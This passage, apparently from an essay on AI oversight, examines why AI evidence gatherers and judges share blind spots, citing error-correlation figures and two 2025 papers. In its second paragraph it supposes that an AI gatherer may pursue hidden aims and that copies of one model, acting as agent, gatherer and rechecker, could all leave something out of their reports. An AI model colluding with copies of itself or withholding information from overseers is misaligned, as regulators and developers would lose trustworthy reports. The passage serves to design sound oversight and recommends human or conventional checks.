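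AI gatherers and judges may also share more blind spots than people do. On the test where Kohli's nine models amounted to 2.2 effective votes, the corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. That comparison is biased in people's favour, because the majority view of 100 annotators counted as the right answer, so a mistake that most of them made could not count as an error. Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models are more likely to make the same mistakes, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

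An AI gatherer may also have aims of its own, as contractors and plant operators do. A regulator usually knows what those parties want, but developers may not know what a model is trying to achieve. If the agent, the gatherer and the rechecker are copies of one model, they may all have the same reason to leave something out. At least some of the rechecks should therefore use people or conventional programs that inspect the environment directly.
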